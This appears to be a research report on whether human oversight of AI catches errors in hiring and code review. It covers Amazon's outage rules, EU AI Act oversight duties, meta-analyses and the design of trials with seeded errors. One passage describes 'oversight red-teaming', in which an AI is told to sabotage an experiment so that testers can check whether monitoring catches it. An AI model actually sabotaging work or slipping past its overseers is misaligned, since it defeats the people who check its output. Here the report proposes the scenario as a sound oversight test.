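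Accounts of the cause differ. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note for an internal meeting that listed AI-assisted changes among the features of recent incidents and described safeguards for new uses of AI as "not yet fully established". Amazon replied that only one of the incidents it reviewed involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. According to GeekWire, Amazon had similarly blamed a December 2025 disruption to its cloud service on badly configured access, not on its AI coding tool.

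If Amazon's explanation is right, a second look at AI-written code would not have prevented the one incident that involved AI. Limits on how far a single engineer's mistake can spread might have prevented it, and would work equally well against mistakes people make without AI.

Amazon's new rules are also disputed. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites reports that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies this. The Safety Mag describes a 90-day period in which engineers must get additional approvals for critical changes, document them more fully and pass automated reliability checks. Amazon's denial and this description could both be accurate if the rules apply to critical changes whether or not the engineer used AI.

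None of these accounts includes a measurement of what the rules achieved. Counting later outages would not show whether the rules worked, because companies tend to introduce such rules after an unusually bad week. Suppose a company has one severe incident a week on average, and the incidents occur independently of each other. It will have a week with four or more about once a year by chance alone. If it introduces a new approval rule after that week, it can expect one incident the following week even if the rule has no effect, a fall of at least 75 percent.

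## Why so few guardrails have been tested

A proper test of Amazon's new rules would have needed outage records that only Amazon holds, some teams that kept working under the old rules, and enough outages to tell an improvement from luck. Studies of hiring and code review usually lack company records, a comparison group, or enough cases.

Some of the causes are well documented. The studies described so far often had no comparison group, had no data on what became of rejected applicants, or used a model that is now outdated. European law also requires oversight without requiring proof that it works. Companies may also refuse access to their data or avoid measuring errors for fear of lawsuits, but this is harder to show. None of these studies counted the trials that companies decided against, so they can't show which cause prevents the most research.

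### Access to company records

To test a guardrail, researchers need the AI's output, the reviewer's decision and the eventual outcome for the same case. The employer owns most of these records and can refuse to share them. For code, researchers can use public repositories, but Duma and colleagues couldn't distinguish silent approval from no review in them. For hiring, Wright and colleagues had to search employers' websites, and only 26 employers replied to their requests for more information.

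Researchers who got access to a company often worked for it. Mesut Kaya is employed at Jobindex, two investigators in the micro1 trial work for micro1, and Meta reported on its own RADAR system. In a study by He and colleagues, the researchers had a company's pull requests but not its issue tracker. These cases show that limited access restricts what researchers can measure, but not how often companies refuse access, because a refusal rarely leads to a publication.

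Relying on willing companies can also distort the published results. Suppose 20 companies test a new review procedure, it works at 10 of them, and only those 10 allow publication. Readers will see only the 10 favourable studies.

### The legal risk of knowing

Employers may avoid testing guardrails because the results could be used against them in a lawsuit. If an employer finds that its recruiters did not change a low impact ratio, a rejected applicant's lawyer may ask for the calculation. The evidence from New York fits this explanation, since several auditors had clients who paid for a bias audit and then declined to publish it. Those clients did measure, though, so the evidence shows only that companies avoid publishing bad results. It is a guess that others avoid obtaining them.

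A software company could face a similar problem. If it plants errors in code and learns that reviewers miss 40 percent of them, it will find it harder to tell a customer after a failure that it had taken reasonable care. The code-review studies discussed so far did not examine whether this deters companies from running such tests.

In the EU, data protection law adds another obstacle. An employer that wants to compare selection rates by ethnic origin needs data on ethnic origin, which the law protects as a "special category". The AI Act originally gave only providers of high-risk systems (the companies that develop or sell them) a legal basis for using such data to detect bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 27, 2026, extends that legal basis to employers and other organisations that use the systems.

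An employer can use this permission only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict access and delete the data once it has corrected the bias. It may not send the data to other parties or let them see it, which would make it difficult for a university team to check the analysis. The regulation does not require deployers to look for bias. Gender is not a special category, so an employer can compare men and women without this permission.

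### No comparison group

Companies have understandable reasons to introduce a guardrail for everyone at once. A manager who believes that a second approval prevents outages won't want half the teams to go without it, and applicants for the same job may object if only some of them get a human review. But then nobody is working under the old procedure, so researchers can only compare the months before the change with the months after.

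At the company He and colleagues studied, no part of the business kept the old review process, so there was no comparison group. Meta gave up its control group when it released later versions of its tool for writing corrections, because it wanted everyone to have the best version. Hoffman and colleagues could estimate the effect of a hiring test because firms introduced it gradually across locations. But managers could overrule the test everywhere it was used, so the same comparison couldn't show the effect of letting them overrule it.

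Companies also tend to introduce several guardrails at once. Amazon's 90-day programme combined additional approvals, fuller documentation and automated reliability checks, according to The Safety Mag. Three measures allow eight possible combinations, and a company that goes from none to all three observes only two of them. If incidents then fall by half, the drop could be due entirely to the approvals or entirely to the automated checks. The company would want to know which, because approvals take up senior engineers' time every week.

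### Serious failures are rare

The failures that worry employers most are also the hardest to study. Suppose 1 in 1,000 pull requests causes a serious outage and a second reviewer would halve that rate. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5 percent significance level, a randomised trial needs roughly this many pull requests in each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

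Here p₁ is the failure rate without the second reviewer and p₂ is the rate with one. With rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, the test needs about 47,000 pull requests per group, or 94,000 in total. The company in the study by He and colleagues would need about 13 months to produce that many at its average pace. A team with 500 pull requests a month would need almost 16 years.

Common faults are much easier to study. If 10 percent of pull requests contain a minor fault and the second reviewer halves that, the same formula gives about 430 pull requests per group, which the small team could collect in less than two months. This helps explain why researchers so often measure comments, reverts and merging times. But a trial showing that a guardrail reduces minor faults can't show whether it also reduces rare faults such as outages.

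### Unknown outcomes for rejected applicants

An employer sees job performance only for the people it hires. Suppose an AI screens 1,000 applicants and rejects 700, and the employer hires 50 of the other 300. Managers will notice if 10 of the 50 perform badly, but the company will have no record of it if 60 of the 700 would have been excellent. An employer that learns only from bad hires will tend to make its screening stricter, which can lead it to reject more good applicants without knowing.

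The gap is a particular problem for a review meant to reinstate wrongly rejected applicants. Suppose a recruiter reopens some of the 700 files and reinstates 20 people, 15 of whom do well in the job. Nobody knows how many suitable applicants she missed, and the success rate of the people she reinstated can't be used to estimate that number, because she presumably picked the most promising files.

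The hiring studies partly avoided the problem. Dell'Acqua knew the correct answer for every applicant, but that answer was a mathematics score, not job performance. Hoffman and colleagues followed applicants whom managers had passed over and later hired, who may have been better than the applicants who were never hired. The Monash University researchers looked at applicants' careers a year later. Careers depend partly on other employers' decisions, so if those employers undervalue certain people, an AI that also undervalues them will appear to predict well.

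Code review has a milder version of this problem. Faults in merged code can surface later, but a good change that a reviewer blocks never runs, so the company doesn't find out what it lost. The developer can, however, argue with the reviewer or resubmit the change.

### Models change faster than results appear

Tufano and colleagues' experiment on code review used GPT-4, and Shen and Tamkin's experiment on learning used GPT-4o. Readers of either study now have to guess how much the results would change with a current model.

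Reviews of many experiments are slower still. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes an automated successor meant to shorten the delay. AI agents search for new experiments on generative AI, extract the results and update the averages on a schedule. But the system accepts only peer-reviewed papers, so it still has to wait for journals and conferences. The agents can also misread a paper, and the researchers' own checks covered only 30 papers at each step.

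An employer's tests of its own guardrail can also go out of date before they finish. If a test takes three months and the vendor updates the model every two months, the results will always describe a version that the company no longer uses. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) see no settled answer to how often organisations should repeat such tests after an update or a change of staff.

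A result about reviewers may stay valid longer than a result about the AI's accuracy. If recruiters miss errors because they see the AI's ranking before they read the file, they will probably keep missing errors after the AI is updated. But the number of bad decisions this causes will change with the number and type of errors the AI makes.

### EU law requires oversight but not proof

The AI Act classes AI used for recruitment as high-risk and imposes duties on both the system's provider and the employer that deploys it. AI that writes ordinary software is not on the list of high-risk uses, so these duties generally apply to a recruiter's employer but not to a software developer's.

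According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The Act requires two people to confirm a result separately only for certain biometric identification systems, not for hiring systems.

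The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the employer's duties. Employers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system's operation and tell applicants that it plays a part in decisions about them. If they have reason to think that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when they follow the instructions, they must suspend its use. They must keep its logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for some tests of a guardrail, because an employer that deletes its logs after six months can't compare the AI's recommendations with people's performance a year into the job.

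Neither article requires an employer to measure how many of the AI's wrong recommendations its overseers correct. The monitoring duty covers only the AI system, so a recruiter could have training, authority and a stop button and still approve every bad recommendation without the employer having to measure it.

Langer and colleagues describe two ways of checking compliance. An auditor with a checklist would ask whether overseers have been trained and whether a stop button exists. An empirical test would have overseers work with the system for a set time and record whether they notice bad outputs and override them correctly. The checklist is easy to apply but may pass oversight that doesn't work. The test gives evidence of whether oversight works, but it needs people trained in research methods, and its results may not apply to another workplace. For fairness, there may be no agreed right answer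 to test against, because several definitions exist and no system can satisfy them all at once.

Langer and colleagues warn that without clear standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. Their warning is an argument about the future of compliance testing and doesn't report how companies behave. An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams point to an organisation chart and assume that it is enough to document their oversight, but it gives no figures on how common this is.

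The division of duties between provider and employer adds to the difficulty. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, point out that the provider decides which oversight measures a system needs, although the employer knows more about where and how people will use it. The Act does not require the two to cooperate before the employer starts using the system. Corrêa and colleagues argue that employers' freedom to organise oversight implies a duty to test it first, but the Act does not state such a duty.

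Employers don't have to meet these requirements yet. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the regulation of July 2026 delayed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, according to the National Law Review. The new date for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, is August 2, 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The EU says it delayed the requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance more expensive.

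The delay gives employers another 16 months without a legal reason to examine their oversight, though it can't explain why research was scarce before 2026. Some systems will have longer, because providers can keep selling a type and model that was lawfully on the market before the cut-off date without meeting the new requirements until they change its design significantly.

The same regulation weakened the rule on staff training. Employers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. They still have a separate duty to assign competent and trained overseers, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

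New York's Local Law 144 requires measurement of the tool's impact ratios but not of the recruiter's corrections, and employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers them.

### What older research on automation shows

Decades of research on how people supervise machines support some firm conclusions, so employers could reasonably ask why anyone needs new trials. In 1996, Mosier and colleagues found that people who felt more accountable also checked more, which is a reason to try making recruiters or code reviewers explain their decisions. However, conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more, so an instruction from an employer might not have the same effect.

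In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green reviews the evidence and finds that the vast majority of research suggests people can't reliably protect against an algorithm's errors and biases. Green argues that policies that assume they can create a false sense of security and make it easier for vendors and policymakers to escape responsibility for the harm. If Green is right, an untested human review may be worse than none, because without it the employer would have been more cautious about using the AI.

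Vaccaro and colleagues put numbers on part of this. Their 2024 analysis covers 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means a result 2.3 points lower. Their 2026 analysis repeated the comparison for generative AI, with almost no overlap in the papers:

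| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

In both analyses, people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

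One set of experiments in the 2024 analysis used the same procedure for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. When identifying birds, the AI alone was also right 73 percent of the time, but people alone were right 81 percent of the time and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

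These comparisons with AI alone come close to trials of a guardrail because they add a person to the AI, and that person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems. Employers therefore have good reason to doubt that a final human decision will improve accuracy when the AI is better at the task than the person. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were also less accurate with the 85 percent accurate AI than the AI was alone.

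The older research leaves most of an employer's practical questions unanswered. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis, about 9 percent, include a comparison with AI alone. The rest show only whether AI helps people, so they can't be used to judge whether people improve on the AI. An employer also can't learn from either analysis whether a particular recruiter should read the file before seeing the score, or how much time she needs. Results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor prediction for any one workplace.

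Average performance can also hide whether a guardrail catches the serious errors it is meant to catch. Suppose an AI makes 10 errors, 2 of them serious, in 100 decisions. A reviewer corrects both serious errors but adds 4 trivial ones. The total rises from 10 to 12, so the reviewer would count as a failure in an analysis of accuracy, even though the employer might prefer the result.

### What carries over to language models and agents

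The tendency to follow bad advice should carry over to generative AI. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment reproduced a bias that the investigators had derived from language models, and the similar results of the two meta-analyses suggest that generative AI hasn't removed the difficulty of combining people and machines. Reviewers will probably still need knowledge that the AI lacks. Other findings are less certain to apply.

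Many experiments give people a fixed number of cases and time to consider them. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment had 44 applications, and the developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment each had three programs. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and many got no human review. An experiment that requires everyone to give an answer can't detect reviews that never happen. Short experiments may therefore make human review look better than it would be with a growing queue.

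Older systems often gave a score or a label, whereas a language model can write a convincing paragraph to support a wrong answer. The 2024 analysis found that explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI helped people more when it gave an explanation, but they were comparing different experiments, which may have differed in other ways.

Even if explanations do raise average performance, they could make reviewers worse at catching errors. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 900 are right:

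| | Right recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations overridden | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 720 of 900 | 40 of 100 | 760 |
| With explanations | 855 of 900 | 10 of 100 | 865 |

The explanations make people more willing to follow the AI, which usually helps, but people then catch only 10 percent of its errors instead of 40 percent. Corrêa and colleagues review research that points to this danger, since people may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent.

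**Open-ended tasks.** About 85 percent of the results in the 2024 analysis came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options. A recruiter deciding whether to invite an applicant has such a task, so the older research is a fairly good guide to her work. A developer reviewing 800 lines of code, however, has to find faults that could be anywhere, and there may be many correct ways to write the program. The analysis found better results for tasks in which people and AI created something, but the average gain of 0.19 over the better of the two alone was not statistically significant. That gain also measures the quality of what people produced with the AI, not how many faults they found in its work.

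**Changing error patterns.** People can learn where a stable system tends to fail. A recruiter who notices that her system misreads foreign degrees can check every application that lists one. If an update fixes that problem but makes the system undervalue applicants with career breaks, her habit won't catch the new errors, and she may trust the system more because the old ones have disappeared. A language model's answers can also change with the wording of its instructions, so two recruiters using the same system may see different mistakes. Training that worked with older automation may therefore become outdated faster with these systems, although none of the studies discussed so far tracked reviewers through an update.

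## How to design a study that would answer the question

An employer that wants to test a guardrail first names the failure it wants to prevent and chooses an outcome that would reveal it. It then settles on one version of the AI, decides what to randomise and works out how many cases it needs. It registers the plan before starting. During the study it records which model version produced each output, and afterwards it publishes the result even if the guardrail made no difference.

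### Name the failure and choose the outcome

The claim "reviewers approve AI-written changes that need a repair within 90 days" is specific enough to test, unlike "oversight is too weak", because it specifies who makes the error, what the error is and how long to wait for it.

A company that doesn't know where errors get through can start by studying errors that already got through. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes "oversight effectiveness retrospectives" for companies that use AI to do AI research, and the method would suit other software teams too. The company takes a random sample of AI-generated outputs, such as pull requests. For each one, it records whether and how a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, what defects the output had, how serious they were and when someone found them.

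Suppose a sample of 300 pull requests has 30 known defects. Reviewers found 18, automated tests found 7 after merging, and customers found 5, so 12 of the 30, or 40 percent, got past review. If 9 of those 12 were in database changes, adding a second reviewer who knows the database is a more promising guardrail to test than spending longer on every review.

This measure takes the most effort of the oversight measures that Chan and colleagues recommend to companies. Many outputs are partly human work, so the company needs a way to label which parts the AI wrote. Later checks may be better at catching human mistakes than AI ones, which would make the AI's work look cleaner than it is. Bodkin and colleagues also point out that the proposal sets no level at which a company should act.

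A retrospective study can give an experiment a target and a realistic baseline rate. It can't show the effect of review, though, because the changes people review closely differ from those they approve with little scrutiny.

The study should measure an outcome that is close to the harm and common enough to measure reliably. For code, this could be the share of pull requests in which a defect is found within 90 days of merging. The engineers who decide what counts as a defect should not know which kind of review each change had. For hiring, the study needs override rates for both wrong and right recommendations, because a recruiter who overrode the AI every time would correct all the wrong ones.

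During the trial, nobody's bonus should depend on the outcome being measured. If managers reward teams for having few escaped defects, some teams will start recording defects as "improvements". He et al. warn of the same problem with their company's target for merged pull requests.

### Keep the AI fixed

Everyone in the trial should get output from the same version of the AI, with the same instructions, cut-off score and screen layout. If the AI is updated halfway through, the result would average over two systems and might not describe either one. If the vendor won't freeze the version, the employer can randomise again under each version and report the results separately.

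The system should also store its recommendation for every case, including those where the reviewer doesn't see it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, call this deploying the tool silently. Without the stored recommendations, nobody could tell whether a recruiter who judged an applicant before seeing the score would have been shown a good recommendation or a bad one.

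### Choose what to randomise

An employer can randomise cases, reviewers, teams or whole sites. Larger units keep the two procedures further apart, but there are fewer of them.

| Unit | What speaks for it | Main risk | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | Needs the fewest cases, and compares each reviewer with herself | Habits carry over from one case to the next | A second reviewer for some pull requests |
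| Reviewer | Each person learns only one procedure | Colleagues swap advice | Judging the applicant before seeing the score |
| Team | Includes effects on shared workload and habits | Most companies have too few teams | A new approval rule |
| Site | Little contact between the groups | Sites differ widely, and there are very few | Monthly reports on overrides |

The risk in the first two rows is spillover, where one group's treatment affects the other group's results. Suppose a recruiter's catch rate rises from 50 to 70 percent when she records her own judgement first. An employer asks her to do this for a random half of her applicants. She gets into the habit and does it in her head for many of the others, so her catch rate for the other half rises to 60 percent. The trial finds a benefit of 10 points instead of the true 20, and it would need almost four times as many errors to detect it.

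*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) shows mathematically that spillover can distort a result in either direction. It examines trials in which people see an AI's advice for some cases but not others. Its first model assumes that people follow advice more if they see it more often. Suppose that in 20 percent of cases the AI recommends rejecting someone the recruiter would have accepted. If she sees the advice every time, she follows 70 percent of these recommendations, and her rejection rate rises by 14 percentage points. If she sees the advice half the time, she follows only 50 percent of the ones she sees, and the trial measures a rise of 10 points.

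In the second model, people tire of frequent alarms. A reviewer who sees the AI's warnings for only half of her cases takes each one more seriously than if she saw them for every case, so the trial overestimates their effect in full use.

Raji and Liu also ran simulations with data from a trial of risk scores in a Wisconsin court. Spreading the advice differently across simulated judges changed the estimated effect up to tenfold for one group of defendants and hardly at all for another. They had to assume how the judges would behave, so the simulations show only how large the error could be.

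To test whether a new procedure also changes how reviewers handle ordinary cases, an employer can randomise at two levels. It randomly assigns reviewers to use the procedure for all, half or none of their cases, and then randomly chooses which cases get it in the "half" group. The employer can then compare ordinary cases handled by the "half" group with those handled by the "none" group. If the "half" group has a higher catch rate on these cases, its reviewers have carried the new habit over to ordinary cases.

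### An illustrative trial of a second code reviewer

Suppose a company wants to know whether a second human reviewer would reduce the share of AI-written pull requests with an escaped defect from 5 to 4 percent. The company is the same size as the one He and colleagues studied, but the defect rates are assumptions.

If the company randomises individual pull requests, the formula used earlier for rare outages shows that each group needs

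(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.96] / (0.05 − 0.04)² ≈ 6,735.

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The two groups together need 13,470 pull requests. At about 7,000 a month, the company would have them in two months. It would then wait 90 days for defects to surface in the last ones.

Randomising teams takes far more, because pull requests from the same team tend to be alike. A careful team has few defects with or without a second reviewer, so its hundredth pull request adds less information than the first one from a new team. Statisticians describe this likeness with a within-team correlation, ρ. If each team contributes m pull requests, the sample must grow by a factor of

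1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With 100 pull requests per team and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98. Each group then needs 6,735 × 2.98 / 100 ≈ 201 teams.

Waiting for more pull requests from the same teams reduces the number of teams needed, but never below about 135 per group (6,735 × 0.02). If the correlation were 0.05 instead of 0.02, the minimum would be 337.

A company with 802 developers in teams of eight has about 100 teams, or 50 per group. This is an overestimate, because 802 counts every developer who appeared in the company's records over 28 months. Even with unlimited time, the trial could reliably detect a fall from 5 percent only if the rate dropped to about 3.4 percent or lower. The company can get an answer within half a year by randomising pull requests. If it randomises teams instead, it will probably never get one unless the second reviewer is much more effective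 than expected.

Randomising which pull requests get a second reviewer can still bias the result. If every change normally has one reviewer, adding a second for half of them increases the review work by 50 percent. Reviewers who have to fit this in will read the other changes less carefully, and the worse reviews in the comparison group will make the second review look more effective than it is. The company can prevent this by giving the second reviews to people with time set aside for them.

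The first reviewer may also be less careful if she knows that a colleague will check the change after her. The company should tell her anyway, because she would know in normal use, and any loss of care is part of the guardrail's effect. Authors should learn which group a change is in only after submitting it, because otherwise they could split or delay changes to avoid the extra review.

If spillover between pull requests is a serious concern, each team can use one reviewer in some weeks and two in others, with the weeks chosen at random. This compares each team with itself, which removes the stable differences between teams that make the other design need such a large sample. A week also gives people time to settle into one routine, though some habits will carry over into the next week.

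If a second review takes 20 minutes, 6,735 of them take 2,245 hours. A fall in escaped defects from 5 to 4 percent would prevent about 67 in that group, or one for every 33 hours of reviewing. For a company whose typical escaped defect takes an afternoon to repair, even a statistically significant result would be a poor reason to adopt the rule. Such a company might do better to test second reviews only for changes to payments or logins, where preventing a single defect can be worth far more than 33 hours of reviewing.

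### Seeded errors in hiring

Recruitment produces no list of the mistakes that get past reviewers, so a trial has to include wrong AI scores for applications whose correct assessment is known. The employer can take the application of someone who was clearly suitable, change the identifying details, and give it a low AI score. It can also give a high score to someone who lacks an essential qualification. The employer then puts these applications in the ordinary queue and counts how many of the wrong scores recruiters correct.

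To estimate the catch rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, the employer needs

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.10² ≈ 97 seeds.

The formula uses a catch rate of 50 percent because the estimate is least precise at that rate. If 1 percent of the cases are seeds, 97 seeds require 9,700 cases, which would take nearly five months for an employer that receives 2,000 applications a month.

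Seeding 5 percent would reduce the total to 1,940 cases, but recruiters who see an odd recommendation every 20 files may start looking for them, which would raise the catch rate above that of an ordinary day. The employer might accept this if it plans to keep seeding at that rate permanently, since the extra alertness would be part of the guardrail.

The 97 seeds must also be independent of each other. An employer who shows ten seeds to one recruiter learns more about her than about her colleagues. If each recruiter sees about ten seeds and results from the same recruiter have a correlation of 0.1, the factor from the code example is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, and the employer needs about 185 seeds.

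An employer that places seeds only among the files recruiters open will learn how well recruiters assess those files, but nothing about the applicants they never see. If recruiters normally open only the top 100 files, a suitable applicant seeded at position 600 will go unread. That should count as a miss, because a real applicant in that position would have been rejected too.

How hard the seeded errors are to spot matters just as much. A nursing applicant without a nursing licence is easy to spot, so a 95 percent catch rate on such cases would not be reassuring. It is better to copy errors that colleagues have found when reassessing old files, in roughly the same proportions.

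Chan and colleagues propose a tougher version of this test for AI companies, called oversight red-teaming. They would instruct an AI to undermine the work, for instance by sabotaging an experiment, and see whether the usual oversight catches it. For ordinary employers, testing for unintentional mistakes is more urgent, but it would also be useful to include cases where an AI has been told to write a persuasive summary of an unsuitable applicant.

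### Protecting real applicants

The employer should never change a real person's score to see whether anyone notices. It should invent the seeds or base them on old applications from people who have agreed to this use.

An invented applicant can harm a real one by taking a place on the shortlist. If a recruiter picks ten people and one is invented, the employer should record her choice, remove the invented applicant and ask her to pick another. Seeded faults in code could also do harm, so a technical block should stop anyone from merging them.

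A trial that compares two ways of reviewing real applicants should keep every existing safeguard and test an added one, so that applicants in the comparison group get the same review they would have had without the trial. Before the employer sends out rejections, someone outside the trial can reassess a sample from both groups and reinstate anyone the recruiter wrongly rejected. The trial still counts the recruiter's original decisions, so these corrections don't affect its results.

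Someone without a stake in the result should be able to see the impact ratios during the trial and stop it under a rule written in advance. Early ratios vary a lot by chance, so the rule should require a minimum number of applicants before the trial can be stopped.

The employer should also protect recruiters by telling them that seeded errors will appear, though not when, and promising not to discipline them for their individual results. Recruiters who fear for their jobs may override anything unusual, which would raise both the catch rate and the number of wrong overrides.

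### Measuring real outcomes when rejected applicants disappear

Planting known errors tests whether recruiters notice them. An employer may also want to know whether a guardrail leads to better hires, but it can't observe how rejected applicants would have performed. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) addresses part of this problem with a method that randomises, case by case, whether a person sees the AI's recommendation before deciding.

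Suppose an employer randomly assigns applicants to two groups of 1,000, puts each group through a different procedure, and hires 100 people from each.

| | Procedure A | Procedure B |
|---|---|---|
| Hired and did well | 70 | 80 |
| Hired and did badly | 30 | 20 |
| Rejected but would have done well | G − 70 | G − 80 |

G is the number of applicants in each group who would do well if hired. Nobody knows G, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. Procedure B therefore rejected 10 fewer good applicants than A, whatever G is. It also hired 10 fewer bad ones, so it made 20 fewer wrong decisions per 1,000 applicants. The total number of wrong decisions under either procedure remains unknown.

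Ben-Michael and colleagues compare decisions made with and without AI advice, so their study is a trial of the AI. Their calculations work equally well if both groups use the same AI and differ only in how the recruiter reviews its output.

The method works only under three conditions. Assignment must be random, or at least unrelated to the outcome once the researchers have adjusted for what they know about each case. Every case must have some chance of being assigned to either group. The procedure must affect the outcome only through the decision, so neither the applicant nor the manager who later rates the new employee should know which procedure applied.

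The method can also estimate how the AI would have done alone, even if the study has no group in which the AI makes the decisions. Comparing that estimate with the results of human review shows what the review adds. Suppose the AI would have hired 100 people. The recruiter hired 70 of them, turned down the other 30 and hired 30 different people, of whom 24 did well and 6 did badly. Among the people she added, she made 6 errors by hiring those who did badly, while the AI would have made 24 by rejecting those who did well. How the 30 she turned down would have done is unknown. Overall, she could have made anywhere from 48 fewer errors than the AI, if all 30 would have done badly, to 12 more, if all would have done well. This range narrows the more often the recruiter and the AI agree on whom to hire.

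Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to the Wisconsin trial. In a random selection of cases, a Dane County judge deciding whether to demand cash bail saw a recommendation based on a risk score. In the interim data on 1,891 cases, the judge's decisions matched the recommendation 70 percent of the time when the judge hadn't seen it and 75.5 percent of the time when the judge had, but the rate of wrong decisions didn't change. The recommendation alone would have predicted missed court dates and new violent crime worse than the judge did. Following it would have tended to mean demanding bail from people who would have caused no trouble. This evidence suggests that the judge's power to depart from the recommendation was a useful guardrail in that court.

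The method assumes that advice in one case doesn't affect decisions in another. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this more plausible, and an earlier statistical test had found no sign of such spillover. Raji and Liu reply that the test could not have detected the kind of spillover they worry about. It checks whether the order of the cases matters, but shuffling the order doesn't change the judge's overall exposure to the advice. The trial had only one judge, so its data can't settle the dispute.

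Hiring has an additional form of spillover, because applicants compete. If two applicants for the same job are in different groups and one gets it, the other can't. The employer should therefore randomise vacancies, so that everyone who applies for a given job goes through the same procedure.

### Phased rollouts and changes over time

Managers who want a guardrail everywhere may accept a delay at some sites. In a phased rollout, also called a stepped wedge, every site eventually gets the guardrail, in random order. Suppose 12 recruiting offices adopt a new review procedure, three at the start of each quarter. Researchers can compare three offices that have the procedure with nine that don't in the first quarter, six with six in the second, and nine with three in the third. In the fourth quarter, every office has the procedure, so no offices remain for comparison.

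The random order makes this better than an ordinary introduction. The developers in the study by He and colleagues also started using AI at different times, but they chose when, which is one reason the size of the effect remains uncertain. A company that already plans a staged introduction can avoid most of this problem with almost no extra work by drawing lots to set the order.

Offices should learn their start date only shortly beforehand. If an office knows in January that the new procedure arrives in July, its recruiters may begin to change how they work in May, and the comparison will underestimate the effect.

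People's behaviour also changes as they get used to an AI tool. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of AI assistance, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with this change. To illustrate the four effects they distinguish, suppose that recruiters make 70 percent of decisions correctly without AI. They get 80 percent right on their first day with it, 74 percent after six months, and 66 percent after the employer takes it away.

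- The immediate effect is +10 points (80 − 70).
- The habituation effect is −6 points (74 − 80).
- The global effect, the sum of those two, is +4 points (74 − 70).
- The skilling effect is −4 points (66 − 70), a sign that people have lost skill.

In a real trial, researchers compare groups only within the same month, so that they don't mistake a change in the applicants or the labour market for an effect of the AI.

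A one-day experiment would measure only the 10 points. The last figure matters most for fallback because it shows how well people would work during an outage.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" to measure all four. Some people always have the AI, some never do, some start at random times and some stop at random times. A trial over five periods has ten such schedules and needs at least one person on each, though reliable estimates take many more. With few participants, a plain comparison of "always" and "never" estimates the overall effect more precisely. The method also assumes that the AI doesn't change and that each decision comes with a single recommendation, so it suits a recruiter's yes-or-no decision better than a review of 800 lines of code.

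The same design can test a guardrail. Everyone keeps using the AI, while the researchers start and stop either the second review or the rule that people make their own judgment before seeing the AI's. If the effect shrank over time, that would show that the guardrail worked while it was new and then became a formality.

### Register the plan, record the versions and publish null results

Before the first case, the researchers should file a dated plan with a public registry, stating the main outcome, the sample size, the stopping rule and how they will handle missing data. If a guardrail has no effect and the trial tests ten independent outcomes at the 5 percent level, there is about a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95^10) of at least one "significant" result. If the plan names a single main outcome, readers will know which result to trust.

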